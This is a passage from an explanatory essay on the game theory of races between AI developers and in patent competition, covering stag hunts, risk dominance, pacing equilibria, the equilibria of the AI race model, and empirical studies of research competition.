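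Their model assumes a form of complementarity, in which a firm's proportional gain from improving its technology rises, or at least does not fall, as its rival's technology advances. Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues until the proportional gain from another month is no greater than the monthly hazard. Suppose two level firms split a market, and each month of lead multiplies the ratio of their shares by about 1.22. An extra month then increases a level firm's share by about a tenth, and the gain shrinks as the firm pulls ahead. After one firm stops, the other behaves as follows.

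| Hazard per month | How long the other firm continues | Its final market share |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Stops at once | 50% |
| 7% | 3 months | 65% |
| 1% | 15 months | 95% |

A firm that stops first at a hazard of 1 per cent gives up nearly the whole market and still faces more than a year of danger from its rival.

A limit that binds everyone avoids this loss of position. Bueno de Mesquita argues in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support industry-wide rules for this reason, since common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace. A company can therefore call for regulation and refuse to slow down alone without contradiction, and its call for regulation is not by itself evidence that it is unusually public-spirited.

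## Can rivals settle on caution without an enforcer?

No higher authority can punish a state that breaks a limit shared with its rivals, and the same may be true for firms. Whether rivals can still hold back depends partly on what a developer gains by racing against a cautious rival.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose each developer gets 3 if both are cautious and 2 if both race, while a developer that races against a cautious rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. A developer then gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if its rival is cautious, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. The only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer joint caution.

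A stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the others will, but not otherwise. In the AI version, a developer prefers caution if its rival is cautious and racing if its rival races, so joint caution and joint racing are both equilibria. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma instead if each developer preferred racing against a cautious rival to joint caution.

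Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a race to the bottom that resembles the prisoner's dilemma. A company that spends less on safety gains ground on its rivals, so they cut their spending too. All of them end up roughly where they started, but with riskier systems. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first, and the paper acknowledges that late entrants to a market often do better. Drug companies also gain from speed but don't race to the bottom, and the paper suggests this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make safety failures costly for them.

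Repeated contact can bring the prisoner's dilemma closer to a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues point out that cheating is less attractive to a company that may face retaliation later.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the prisoner's dilemma above and changes its payoffs in three steps until the game becomes a stag hunt. The table's last column adds how likely a rival must be to act cautiously for caution to be the better choice.

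| Argument | Both cautious | Racing alone | Cautious alone | Both racing | Required probability of caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | None is enough |
| A race makes catastrophes more likely | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | None is enough |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Even certainty gives only a tie |
| Cooperation reduces the dangers | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Above 33% |

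The first step rests on several dangers, including loss of control, misuse and a preventive war by the losing side. Research on making AI follow its designers' intentions would address only some of them. For the second step, the paper argues that domination may require a very large lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. The third step is based on the benefits of joint safety research and agreed rules, and perhaps of deterrence.

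The first step lowers the payoff only when both developers race, and that change cannot turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But a developer that races alone probably faces many of the same dangers. Suppose it gains W with probability 1 − p and causes a disaster in which it loses D with probability p, while joint caution is worth 0. It then prefers joint caution whenever p is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if D equals W, and 10 per cent if D is nine times W.

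Danger alone may not stop racing from being an equilibrium, because a developer that stays out of the race is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival, as in Tan's model of deployment.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attach importance only to the ranking of their payoffs. The ranking is enough to make joint caution an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine how sure each side must be that the other will be cautious. If joint caution were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the ranking would be the same, but each side would need to be 91 per cent sure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that a state that races out of fear may provoke its rival into racing.

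In Roussel and colleagues' model, the AI race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how much harm states think a catastrophe would do compared with the benefits of winning. If they think the harm would be relatively small, they race, especially when they are close in capability, and some of these cases are prisoner's dilemmas. If they think it would be greater, the game can become a stag hunt, and if greater still, each state pauses whatever the other does. When the winner gains a smaller advantage, a joint pause becomes stable at a lower level of harm. People may therefore disagree about which game describes the AI race because they disagree about the size of the danger, even if they accept the same logic.

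### How much trust caution requires

The following stag hunt shows one developer's payoffs.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival is cautious with probability p, caution is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Caution is the better choice only if p is above 2/3.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: greater trust (here, a higher p), a larger reward for joint caution, a smaller loss from being cautious alone, a smaller gain from racing against a cautious rival, and a worse outcome when both race. In this example, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the required probability from 2/3 to 1/2.

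The effect of trust reverses if joint racing is worse than letting the rival win. Suppose a developer's payoff is 4 if both are cautious, 5 if it races while its rival is cautious, 1 if only it is cautious, and 0 if both race. If the rival is cautious with probability p, the developer's expected payoff is 1 + 3p from caution and 5p from racing, so caution is better only if p is below 1/2. A developer confident of its rival's caution therefore has more reason to race. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their notes.

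### Which equilibrium will the rivals play?

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance in 1988 as a rule for choosing among equilibria. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the rule picks the choice that does better against a rival equally likely to make either one. In the stag hunt above, caution averages 2 and racing 2.5, so racing is risk dominant even though both developers would prefer joint caution. If being cautious alone paid more than 1 instead of 0, caution would average more than 2.5 and become risk dominant.

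Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason in 1993 for assuming even odds about a rival's choice. They studied what they called global games, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. To apply their reasoning here, let d be the danger of racing, so that racing has a payoff of 5 − d against a cautious rival and 4 − d against another racer. The payoffs in the table correspond to d = 2.

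1. If d is above 4, caution is better whatever the rival does. If d is below 1, racing is. Between 1 and 4 there are two equilibria.
2. A developer that estimates d at just under 4 knows that its rival's estimate may be above 4, in which case the rival will be cautious. Even a small chance of this is enough to make caution the better choice.
3. A developer with a slightly lower estimate can then expect caution from rivals with higher ones, so it is cautious too. The same reasoning continues downwards from 4, while similar reasoning in favour of racing continues upwards from 1.
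4. The two chains meet at the estimate where a developer is indifferent if its rival is equally likely to have a higher or a lower estimate. Caution then averages 2 and racing 4.5 − d, so the meeting point is d = 2.5.

The developers therefore race at d = 2. If the payoff from being cautious alone is 1.5, the meeting point falls to 1.75, so they are cautious instead. This reasoning leads to the same equilibrium as risk dominance, however small the errors in the developers' estimates.

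The argument assumes that each developer's error in estimating the danger is private. If both developers see and trust the same precise report on the danger, neither has to guess the other's estimate, and caution and racing can both be equilibria again. A public safety assessment could therefore make caution possible where private doubts had ruled it out, but it could also do the same for racing.

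A promise to compensate any developer that is cautious while its rival races could thus change which equilibrium the developers play. If it works, both are cautious and nobody has to pay. The scheme still needs a guarantor to make the promise credible, even if it doesn't need an enforcer.

Experience with self-regulation also suggests that voluntary caution works better with outside support. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose penalties.

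### When a larger reward goes with less caution

The stag hunt also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each developer chooses caution with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between caution and racing. With the original payoffs, that probability is two thirds.

If the reward for joint caution rises from 4 to 5, caution becomes more attractive, so a developer is indifferent only if its rival is cautious less often. The condition is now 5p = 2 + p, where p is the probability that the rival is cautious, so p falls to 1/2. The chance that both are cautious falls from 44 to 25 per cent, and each developer's average payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.5.

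| How the developers behave | Caution when the reward is 4 | Caution when the reward is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| They play the cautious equilibrium | 100% | 100% |
| They play the racing equilibrium | 0% | 0% |
| They play the mixed equilibrium | 67% | 50% |
| They play the risk-dominant equilibrium | 0% | A tie, then 100% above 5 |

A larger reward for caution can therefore increase caution, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The reduction deserves the least weight, because the mixed equilibrium is unstable. If a developer thinks its rival is slightly more likely to be cautious than the equilibrium requires, its best reply is to be cautious every time. When developers adjust gradually to one another, they move toward full caution if the probability of caution starts above its equilibrium level, and toward full racing if it starts below. The fall in that level from 2/3 to 1/2 therefore lets caution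 spread from a lower starting point.

### Racing and pacing

In a stag hunt, each developer chooses only once, but real developers can watch each other and change speed. In a September 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh model this case to study when profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention.

- *Speed.* At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
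- *Safety.* A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- *Hazard.* There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard never falls as the distance D grows, and it never rises at an accelerating rate.
- *Profit.* A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB), where α is greater than β. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

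This example uses the figures from the earlier discussion of hidden progress, with one unit of time equal to ten years. At full speed, a firm's own progress adds 20 percentage points a year to its profit growth, and its rival's progress subtracts 10. Safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 30 per cent a year.

Under the *racing profile*, both firms go at full speed in every situation. The *pacing profile* is more complicated.

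- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead picks the most profitable moment to slow down and let its rival catch up, which may be immediately, later or never.
- Level firms race if they are below the threshold and advance at speed g if they are on it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.

Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold. If both firms slow down from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) of profit growth, or 5 points in the example. If only one firm slows down, it loses (1 − g)α, or 10 points, because its rival does not slow down too. In either case, the slowdown avoids the hazard as long as both firms stay at or below the threshold. Joint pacing is therefore an equilibrium when the hazard is at least 5 per cent a year, and joint racing is one when the hazard is at most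 10 per cent.

| Hazard of racing, per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.0 | 4.3 | Racing only |
| 9% | 4.0 | 3.4 | Both |
| 12% | 4.0 | 3.1 | Pacing only |

The values are measured in years of current profit and apply to firms that start level on the threshold. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The same two limits then apply.

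Between the limits, the firms face something like a stag hunt. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about if its rival will race regardless. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down against such a rival and resumes racing once the rival has caught up. The firm ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

Joint pacing can be an equilibrium over a wider range of hazards when rivals do each other more harm. If the rival's progress reduced a firm's growth by 15 points instead of 10, the range would start at a hazard of 2.5 per cent, and its upper limit would stay at 10 per cent. Each firm's progress would cancel more of the other's, so the firms would give up less by slowing down together. In the first AI race model, higher enmity instead makes teams less careful or leaves their level of care unchanged.

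The ability to respond quickly also reduces the trust that pacing requires. Suppose that each firm chooses between racing forever and pacing until its rival speeds up. At a hazard of 9 per cent, two pacing firms each get 4.0. If either firm races, the other follows at once and both get about 3.4, the same as if both had raced from the start. A firm therefore loses nothing by starting to pace, however little it trusts its rival. (If firms can hide new models for three years, it needs to be about 77 per cent sure that its rival is pacing too.)

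The pacing profile does not lead to caution from every starting point. In the example with a 9 per cent hazard, level firms above the threshold pause only if safety will catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they race forever, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continuing danger. Two firms that could have paced from the start may therefore be unable to switch to pacing after racing for 15 months.

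### What holds in every equilibrium

In the racing and pacing profiles, firms do not react to past conduct. Fudenberg and Koh also prove some results that hold in every subgame perfect equilibrium, including those in which firms do react to past conduct.

Longer memories do not make permanent pacing possible at lower hazards. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, level firms on the threshold can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every later capability level. They sustain it by threatening to race forever if any firm stops pacing. With the example's profits, the firms again have this preference only if the hazard is at least 5 per cent a year.

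If the hazard is below that limit and firms discount the future heavily enough, level firms on the threshold race forever in every equilibrium. The second condition requires the discount rate plus the effective hazard to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, the sum is at most 35 per cent a year and would have to exceed 50 per cent, so the theorem doesn't apply, and low danger alone may not rule out other arrangements.

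Some of those arrangements can be more profitable than pacing but less safe. When the hazard is constant and both profiles are equilibria, the firms can do better by taking turns at risky development if the discount rate plus the hazard is below α. Each firm accepts the danger during its rival's turn in exchange for a turn of its own.

The paper also gives an upper bound on the probability of disaster in any equilibrium. The argument applies when the firms start level with each other on the threshold, the discount rate exceeds α, and safety advances at more than half of full speed.

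1. A firm can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing. It can often guarantee more by pausing, because its rival then decides how much danger to create, and the rival also wants to survive. Repeating this reasoning from later stages of the game back to earlier ones raises the guarantee towards a limit.
2. For any amount z of cumulative hazard by date t, there is a maximum that the two firms could earn on average. More danger lowers this maximum.
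3. In equilibrium, each firm must earn at least its guarantee. Any z that pushes the maximum average below the guarantee is therefore impossible.

If the largest possible cumulative hazard by some date is 0.2, for example, the probability of disaster by then is at most 18 per cent. The bound holds whichever equilibrium the firms play. But it assumes that firms avoid danger only to protect their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took losses to the rest of society into account.

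### An unstated choice in the first AI race model

One conclusion of the first AI race model also depends on which equilibrium the teams reach. With two teams and public information, Armstrong and colleagues set the leader's safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. At that level or any lower one, the laggard gains nothing by cutting its own safety to win. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss whether lower levels could also be equilibria, but the model's payoffs imply that some are, if the more capable team wins ties.

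1. If the laggard chooses safety t, the leader's best reply is t + Δ (or 1, if that is lower). This is the highest safety at which it still wins.
2. The laggard then gets (1 − e)(t + Δ) by losing. It could win by going just below t, which would be worth almost t.
3. It has no reason to do so if t is at most (1 − e)(t + Δ), which means that t + Δ is at most Δ/e.
4. Since t cannot be below 0, every leader safety from Δ to Δ/e is a Nash equilibrium, up to the limit of 1.

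In the earlier example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.4 and the laggard chose 0.2. There is another equilibrium in which the leader chooses 0.2 and the laggard chooses 0. If the leader became any safer, it would lose to a team whose AI is certain to cause a disaster. Choosing 0 doesn't hurt the laggard, because it loses the race and nobody runs its system.

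Most of these equilibria depend on the laggard making a weakly dominated choice, meaning that another choice never does worse and sometimes does better. For example, safety of 0.1 weakly dominates safety of 0. If the leader's safety is 0.2 or less, the laggard loses either way and gets the same payoff. If the leader's safety is higher, the laggard gets a payoff of 0 by taking no precautions and at least 0.1 by choosing safety of 0.1.

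Suppose that teams can change their safety only in steps of 0.01. If they never make weakly dominated choices, one equilibrium remains, in which the leader chooses 0.42 and the laggard 0.22. With steps of 0.001 these become 0.402 and 0.202. As the steps shrink, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, which is 0.4. (If teams can choose any number at all, the laggard's choice of exactly 0.2 is itself weakly dominated, so the argument works only as a limit.)

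The selection changes the effect of openness. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the average lead is 0.133, which gives the following risks.

| What teams know | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 0.73 |
| Own capability only | – | 0.82 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ | 0.87 |

Letting the teams see each other's capabilities therefore lowers the risk by 9 percentage points in one equilibrium and raises it by 4 in the other. If the leader's safety always equals Δ, public information is more dangerous than private information at every value of μ, as long as enmity, e, is below 1. In that case, enmity does not affect the risk under public information, because the leader's choice does not depend on it. When e equals 1, the two ends of the range coincide, so there is only one equilibrium.

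There are good reasons to prefer Δ/e. Both teams are better off there than at any other equilibrium, and the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues converges to Δ/e as luck disappears from the race. When luck plays a small part, the laggard sometimes wins, so its own recklessness can hurt it. The lower end of the range is more plausible if the leader believes that its rival will take no precautions whatever happens. In that case, publishing capabilities could raise the risk even when μ and enmity are low, unless the laggard can also show that it is taking precautions.

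## What patent race models said about research effort and market leaders

Economists found reversals of this kind in models of patent races, in which firms compete to make an invention and the first to succeed gets the patent. By the mid-1980s, similar models had produced opposite results about how hard each firm works and which firm wins.

### Paying once or paying until someone wins

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compares two earlier models using the following notation. Each of n identical firms chooses an effort x, which is its chance of making the discovery per unit of time. If x is 0.5 a year, for example, the firm has roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of success in the next hundredth of a year. If total effort is X, the discovery takes 1/X years on average, and a firm's chance of making it first is x/X. The patent is worth V on the day of the discovery, firms discount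 the future at rate r, and effort costs c(x).

- Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, has each firm pay for its research once, at the start. Its payoff is xV/(r + X) − c(x).
- Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also titled *Market structure and innovation*, have each firm pay c(x) per year until somebody succeeds. Its payoff is [xV − c(x)]/(r + X), minus any fixed cost of entry.

In Loury's model, each firm does less research when it has more rivals. To see why, let a be the combined effort of a firm's rivals.

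1. A little more effort raises the value of the firm's chance at the patent by V(r + a)/(r + a + x)² per unit. In equilibrium this equals the marginal cost, c′(x).
2. When a rises, this gain changes by V(x − r − a)/(r + a + x)³ per unit.
3. With two or more identical firms, a is at least as large as x, so the change is negative. Each firm therefore cuts its effort.

In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm does more.

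1. Let U be the value of still being in the race, before any fixed cost. A firm that succeeds gains V but gives up U, because the race is over. In equilibrium, c′(x) = V − U.
2. Extra rivals lower U, because one of them is more likely to win first.
3. The gain from succeeding, V − U, is therefore larger, and each firm works harder. (This step also assumes a stable equilibrium, one to which firms return after a small disturbance.)

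Firms' research efforts are strategic substitutes in Loury's model and complements in Lee and Wilde's. This is because a rival's success ends a firm's spending in Lee and Wilde's model, whereas in Loury's the firm has already paid and gets no refund. If r is zero and c(x) = x, the payoff in Loury's model is the same as in Tullock's contest, where effort per contestant also falls as contestants are added.

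The following figures are for a patent worth 100, a discount rate of 10 per cent and a cost of 50x².

| Firms | Loury: each firm's spending | Loury: expected wait | Lee and Wilde: each firm's spending per year | Lee and Wilde: each firm's expected total | Lee and Wilde: expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.4 | 12.1 months | 24.2 | 16.2 | 8.6 months |
| 3 | 10.7 | 8.6 months | 32.8 | 13.0 | 4.9 months |
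| 5 | 7.7 | 6.1 months | 39.7 | 8.7 | 2.7 months |

In both models, the invention comes sooner when there are more firms. In Lee and Wilde's model, adding firms also makes each firm work harder, so total effort rises. Total effort also rises in Loury's model. If it did not rise when a new firm joined, each firm would be doing less than before. Its marginal gain from effort would then be higher and its marginal cost lower (if marginal cost rises with effort), so it would want to do more.

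Part of the contradiction comes from comparing two different measures. In the table, a firm's expected total spending (discounted to the start of the race) falls as firms are added even in Lee and Wilde's model, because the race ends much sooner. Vickers credits Jennifer Reinganum with noting this possibility. Loury's result also applies only once there are at least two firms. With the same numbers, a firm with no rivals spends 8, so the first rival raises its spending and later ones reduce it.

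Loury also concluded that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for all of them together. He found that free entry also brings in too many firms, each operating below its most efficient scale, if larger research programmes are at first more productive per dollar. According to Lee and Wilde, Loury's conclusions about effort and scale depend on how firms pay for research. His conclusions about overinvestment and excessive entry hold under both arrangements.

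Real firms usually pay some costs upfront and others as they go. An AI developer, for instance, buys chips in advance but pays salaries and electricity bills over time. Vickers combines the two models by giving each firm laboratories that it pays for at the start and researchers whom it pays until the race ends. In a simplified version, an additional competitor either raises both kinds of spending or lowers both.

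Vickers also finds that an odd assumption about discounting can explain why firms work harder as time passes in a model that Reinganum published in the early 1980s. Firms in this model can change their effort during the race, and if the race has no final date, their effort eventually grows without limit. The model discounts research costs but not the prize, so the prize becomes ever more valuable relative to the cost of pursuing it. When Vickers discounts both and removes the final date, effort stays constant and equals the effort in Lee and Wilde's model.

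### Does an established firm stay ahead?

The second contradiction concerns a monopolist that races a potential entrant. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery treated the race as an auction, in which the firm willing to spend most on research gets the patent. Suppose that the monopolist's business is worth 15 if it wins the patent and 4 if the entrant wins and they share the market, while the entrant's business is worth 8 if it wins. The monopolist will pay up to 15 − 4 = 11 for the patent and the entrant only 8, so the monopoly survives.

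Economists call this the efficiency effect. A monopoly usually earns more than two competing firms earn together (here 15 against 12), so the monopolist loses more from entry than the entrant gains. The monopolist would win even if its research cost 2 more than the entrant's, and it might then leave the invention unused. According to *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, their thesis is that a monopolist that is bad at research can still outspend better rivals.

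Kenneth Arrow had already given a reason to expect the opposite. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, he showed in 1962 that a monopolist with no fear of entry gains less from a cheaper production process than a competitive firm would. This difference, called the replacement effect, is easiest to see with a drastic innovation, one that makes the old technology irrelevant. Suppose such an innovation is worth 15 to whoever owns it. A firm that currently earns nothing gains the full 15, but a monopolist whose existing business is worth 10 gains only 5, because the new profits replace the old ones.

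In the auction, the monopolist's current profits don't matter, because one firm or the other gets the patent at once. Reinganum's 1983 model made the date of discovery random. The monopolist keeps its current profits until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason than the challenger to hurry. Reinganum concluded that the monopolist invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time.

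A version of Lee and Wilde's model shows both effects at work. Let the incumbent's effort be x and the entrant's y, and let effort cost kx²/2 or ky²/2 a year. The incumbent's existing business would be worth 10 if nobody ever made the discovery. Each firm again sets its marginal cost equal to the value of winning minus the value of still being in the race. After rearrangement, the two conditions are

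kx²/2 + kx(r + y) = r(15 − 10) + y(15 − 4)

ky²/2 + ky(r + x) = 8r + 8x.

The incumbent's reward for effort, on the right of the first line, has two parts. The first is its gain of 5 over its present position, which is less than the entrant's gain of 8 because of the replacement effect. The second is its gain of 11 over losing the race, which is more than 8 because of the efficiency effect. The second part counts for more when the entrant's effort, y, is high. If the innovation is drastic, the winner gets 15 and the loser gets nothing. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the incumbent's chance of winning is then as follows.

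| | Cheap research (k = 20) | Costly research (k = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary innovation | 53% | 43% |
| Drastic innovation | 48% | 35% |

When research is cheap, the invention will come within a year or two anyway, so the incumbent cannot keep its current profits for long and concentrates on not losing to the entrant. When research is costly, the current profits may last for decades, and the incumbent has less reason to hurry. A drastic innovation removes the efficiency effect, because the entrant would also become a monopolist and so values the patent just as highly. Only the replacement effect is left, so the incumbent invests less than the entrant however much research costs. Even in the top left cell, the incumbent wins only slightly more than half the time, whereas in the auction it always wins.

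Gilbert and Newbery replied that the results differed because of the order of moves, not uncertainty. Vickers reviewed the dispute and concluded that no assumption about who moves first is entirely satisfactory when firms must commit to a level of research effort at the start.

Having several incumbents can also overturn the auction result. Suppose entry would cost each of three incumbents 4 and be worth 8 to the entrant. Together the incumbents would pay up to 12 to keep the entrant out, but none would pay more than 4 alone. Vickers finds that a joint venture can solve this problem, but that the incumbents have an incentive to form one only if the patent would not greatly reduce costs.

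### Races that a small lead can end

In the models above, past research doesn't help a firm, so no firm is ever ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's chance of discovery grows with experience. Two firms work at the same fixed pace, and one starts slightly earlier. The late starter can never catch up in experience, although it might still make the discovery first by luck. Research is profitable for a firm working alone, but both firms would lose money if both continued until the discovery.

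1. As a firm gains experience, it eventually reaches a point where continuing is worthwhile even against an active rival.
2. The leader reaches this point first. It will then never quit, while the follower would still lose money by continuing.
3. The follower must therefore quit by then. Both firms can foresee this, so the leader has no reason to quit earlier and the follower has no reason to start.

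Economists call this result ε-preemption, where ε stands for a lead, however small. The result no longer holds if the follower can overtake the leader, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. This can happen when research has two stages, because a follower that gets lucky in the first stage may take the lead.

A follower can also overtake the leader when firms learn about each other's progress late. In another of their models, each firm learns what its rival did in a period only when that period ends. In each period a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose one step costs 1, two steps cost 3, and the patent is worth 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further gets the patent. If they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of getting it.

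In equilibrium, both firms choose their moves at random. If the leader always took one step, the follower would take two and tie, so the leader would do better to take two. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader would waste money. The leader therefore takes two steps 70 per cent of the time, and the follower quits 80 per cent of the time. The leader wins 97 per cent of the time. A follower that is two or more steps behind always quits.

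Halving the delay in news also halves the largest gap at which the follower still competes. With no delay, any lead ends the race. Faster disclosure therefore reduces racing in this model, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's AI race. But here one firm gives up and the other continues without hurrying, while in the AI model both firms hold back.

A firm can lead a patent race without being the closest to the finishing line. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Which firm wins depends on how much each values the prize, how heavily each discounts the future, how efficiently each makes progress and how far each has left to go. An incumbent that values a patent at 11 may therefore deter an entrant that values it at 8, even if the entrant is somewhat closer to the invention.

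*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) gives the follower another way to stay in the race, a risky move that might bring it level with the leader. A follower that is not far behind then keeps competing. As the risk in these moves shrinks to nothing, ε-preemption returns. The follower in Stafford and colleagues' AI race also gambles, but there a failed gamble can harm everyone.

### Do leaders or laggards work harder?

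When progress comes in stages and each stage takes a random amount of time, a follower usually stays in the race but does less research than the leader. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds this in a two-stage race, where both firms do more research if the follower catches up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds similar results in a model where only the gap between the players matters. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows.

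One reason is that a firm gains more from each stage as it approaches the end. For example, a firm with no rivals might have to complete two stages to win a patent worth 100, with the cost function 50x² and a discount rate of 10 per cent. Its project is worth 37 at the start and 64 after the first stage. Completing the first stage therefore adds 27 and completing the second adds 36, and the firm's effort rises in the same proportion. In a race, the leader has fewer stages left, so it has more to gain from its next success.

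Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, finds that the follower can work harder instead. A firm's chance of success in each instant depends on its current effort u and on the knowledge z that it has built up through past effort:

λu + γz^ψ.

If γ is zero, a firm's past effort doesn't affect its chance of success, as in Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's. If γ is positive, the knowledge a firm has built up gives it a chance of success even when it spends nothing, so it can reduce its effort as its knowledge grows. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect.

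The result depends on ψ. At ψ = 1, each additional unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the chance of success. At ψ = 2, each unit adds more than the one before, so a firm that already knows a lot has a strong reason to learn more. The model has no general analytical solution, so Doraszelski solved it by computer for 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with ψ = 1 and half with ψ = 2.

| Finding | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 |
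|---|---|---|
| The follower always spends more than the leader | All cases | 13% of cases |
| The gap in knowledge always narrows | All cases | 68% of cases |
| Firms spend most in total when they are level | No cases | 74% of cases |

These figures exclude about 3 per cent of the combinations because their solutions were too inaccurate. Doraszelski also left out fewer than 1 per cent that contradicted some of the results, after tracing the contradictions to numerical errors.

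The follower works harder than the leader but is still less likely to win. In one example with ψ = 1, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that firms hold in the long run, and the follower starts with none. The follower outspends the leader throughout and closes much of the gap, but wins only 28 per cent of the time. The leader can relax because it loses little of its advantage by doing so.

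The size of the prize can also determine whether a firm spends more or less as its rival progresses. In another of the examples with ψ = 1, a firm cuts its spending as its rival gains knowledge, but it would raise its spending if the patent were worth a hundred times as much.

The result also depends on how the model combines effort and knowledge. Doraszelski adds their effects, so a firm with enough knowledge could win without any further effort. If a discovery required both, the formula would multiply them, and knowledge would make each hour of work more productive. Doraszelski expects that this would shift the balance of effort back towards the leader. Which formula suits AI depends on whether a company's past research mainly gives it a chance of a breakthrough without further work or mainly makes its next experiments more useful.

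The leader in knowledge may also lead an existing market, in which case the replacement effect applies again. Dawid, Keoula and colleagues (2020) study established firms that can add a new product to their range. When research costs both firms the same, the firm with more knowledge should outspend the other only if its share of the existing market is substantially smaller than its rival's. A company that is ahead in research can therefore have less reason to hurry than a rival with fewer existing customers to lose.

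### Evidence from real industries

Doraszelski calls empirical research on these races sparse, but finds that it mostly favours models in which firms compete harder when they fall behind. Khanna (1995) found that makers of high-end computers tried to catch up when they fell behind the technological frontier. Lerner (1997) found that disk-drive makers trailing the industry leader were more likely to innovate. Grabowski and Baxter (1973) found that chemical firms raised their research spending when their rivals did.

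These patterns do not show which model is right. A trailing disk-drive firm may innovate more because it has less knowledge to rely on, as in Doraszelski's model, or because it has fewer existing sales to protect, as in Reinganum's. Chemical companies might raise their budgets together because they are racing, or because they all have the same new scientific opportunity.

In a 2017 study of hard disk drives, Mitsuru Igami tried to separate some of these motives by estimating a model of firms' decisions to adopt a new generation of smaller drives, which competed with the ones established firms already sold. The replacement effect outweighed the efficiency effect in this industry. Established firms had good reason to pre-empt entrants and could innovate more cheaply, but they were slower to adopt the new drives, largely because the new sales would replace their old ones.

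Drug research gives less support to the idea of a race. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson (1994) examined the research programmes of large pharmaceutical companies and found that, after accounting for common influences, each company's spending was only weakly related to its rivals'. Companies also benefited from their rivals' discoveries. Most patent race models leave out such spillovers, and Doraszelski acknowledges that his does too. If a rival's success helps a company's research, the company has less reason to match every increase in the rival's budget.

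Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) studied competition and innovation across many British industries, measuring innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They found an inverted U, with innovation rising at first as competition increases, then falling. In their explanation, which combines two of the responses above, firms that are level innovate to escape close rivals, but a firm that is far behind has less reason to catch up if competition will take away most of its reward. More competition therefore encourages innovation where most firms are level and discourages it where many are behind. A study with data from only one side of the peak would find only the positive effect or only the negative one.

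## The charge that game theory can explain anything, and the search for bounds

The contradictions among patent race models were part of a wider problem. Industrial economists study how firms compete when a market has few sellers, and since the 1930s they had hoped to predict firms' behaviour from observable features of a market. In the 1980s, game theory gave them many precise models, but the predictions often depended on details that nobody could observe. Schmalensee's *On a Level with Dentists?* (2012) lists several, such as whether firms choose prices or quantities, whether they move at the same time or in turn, and whether time passes continuously or in steps.

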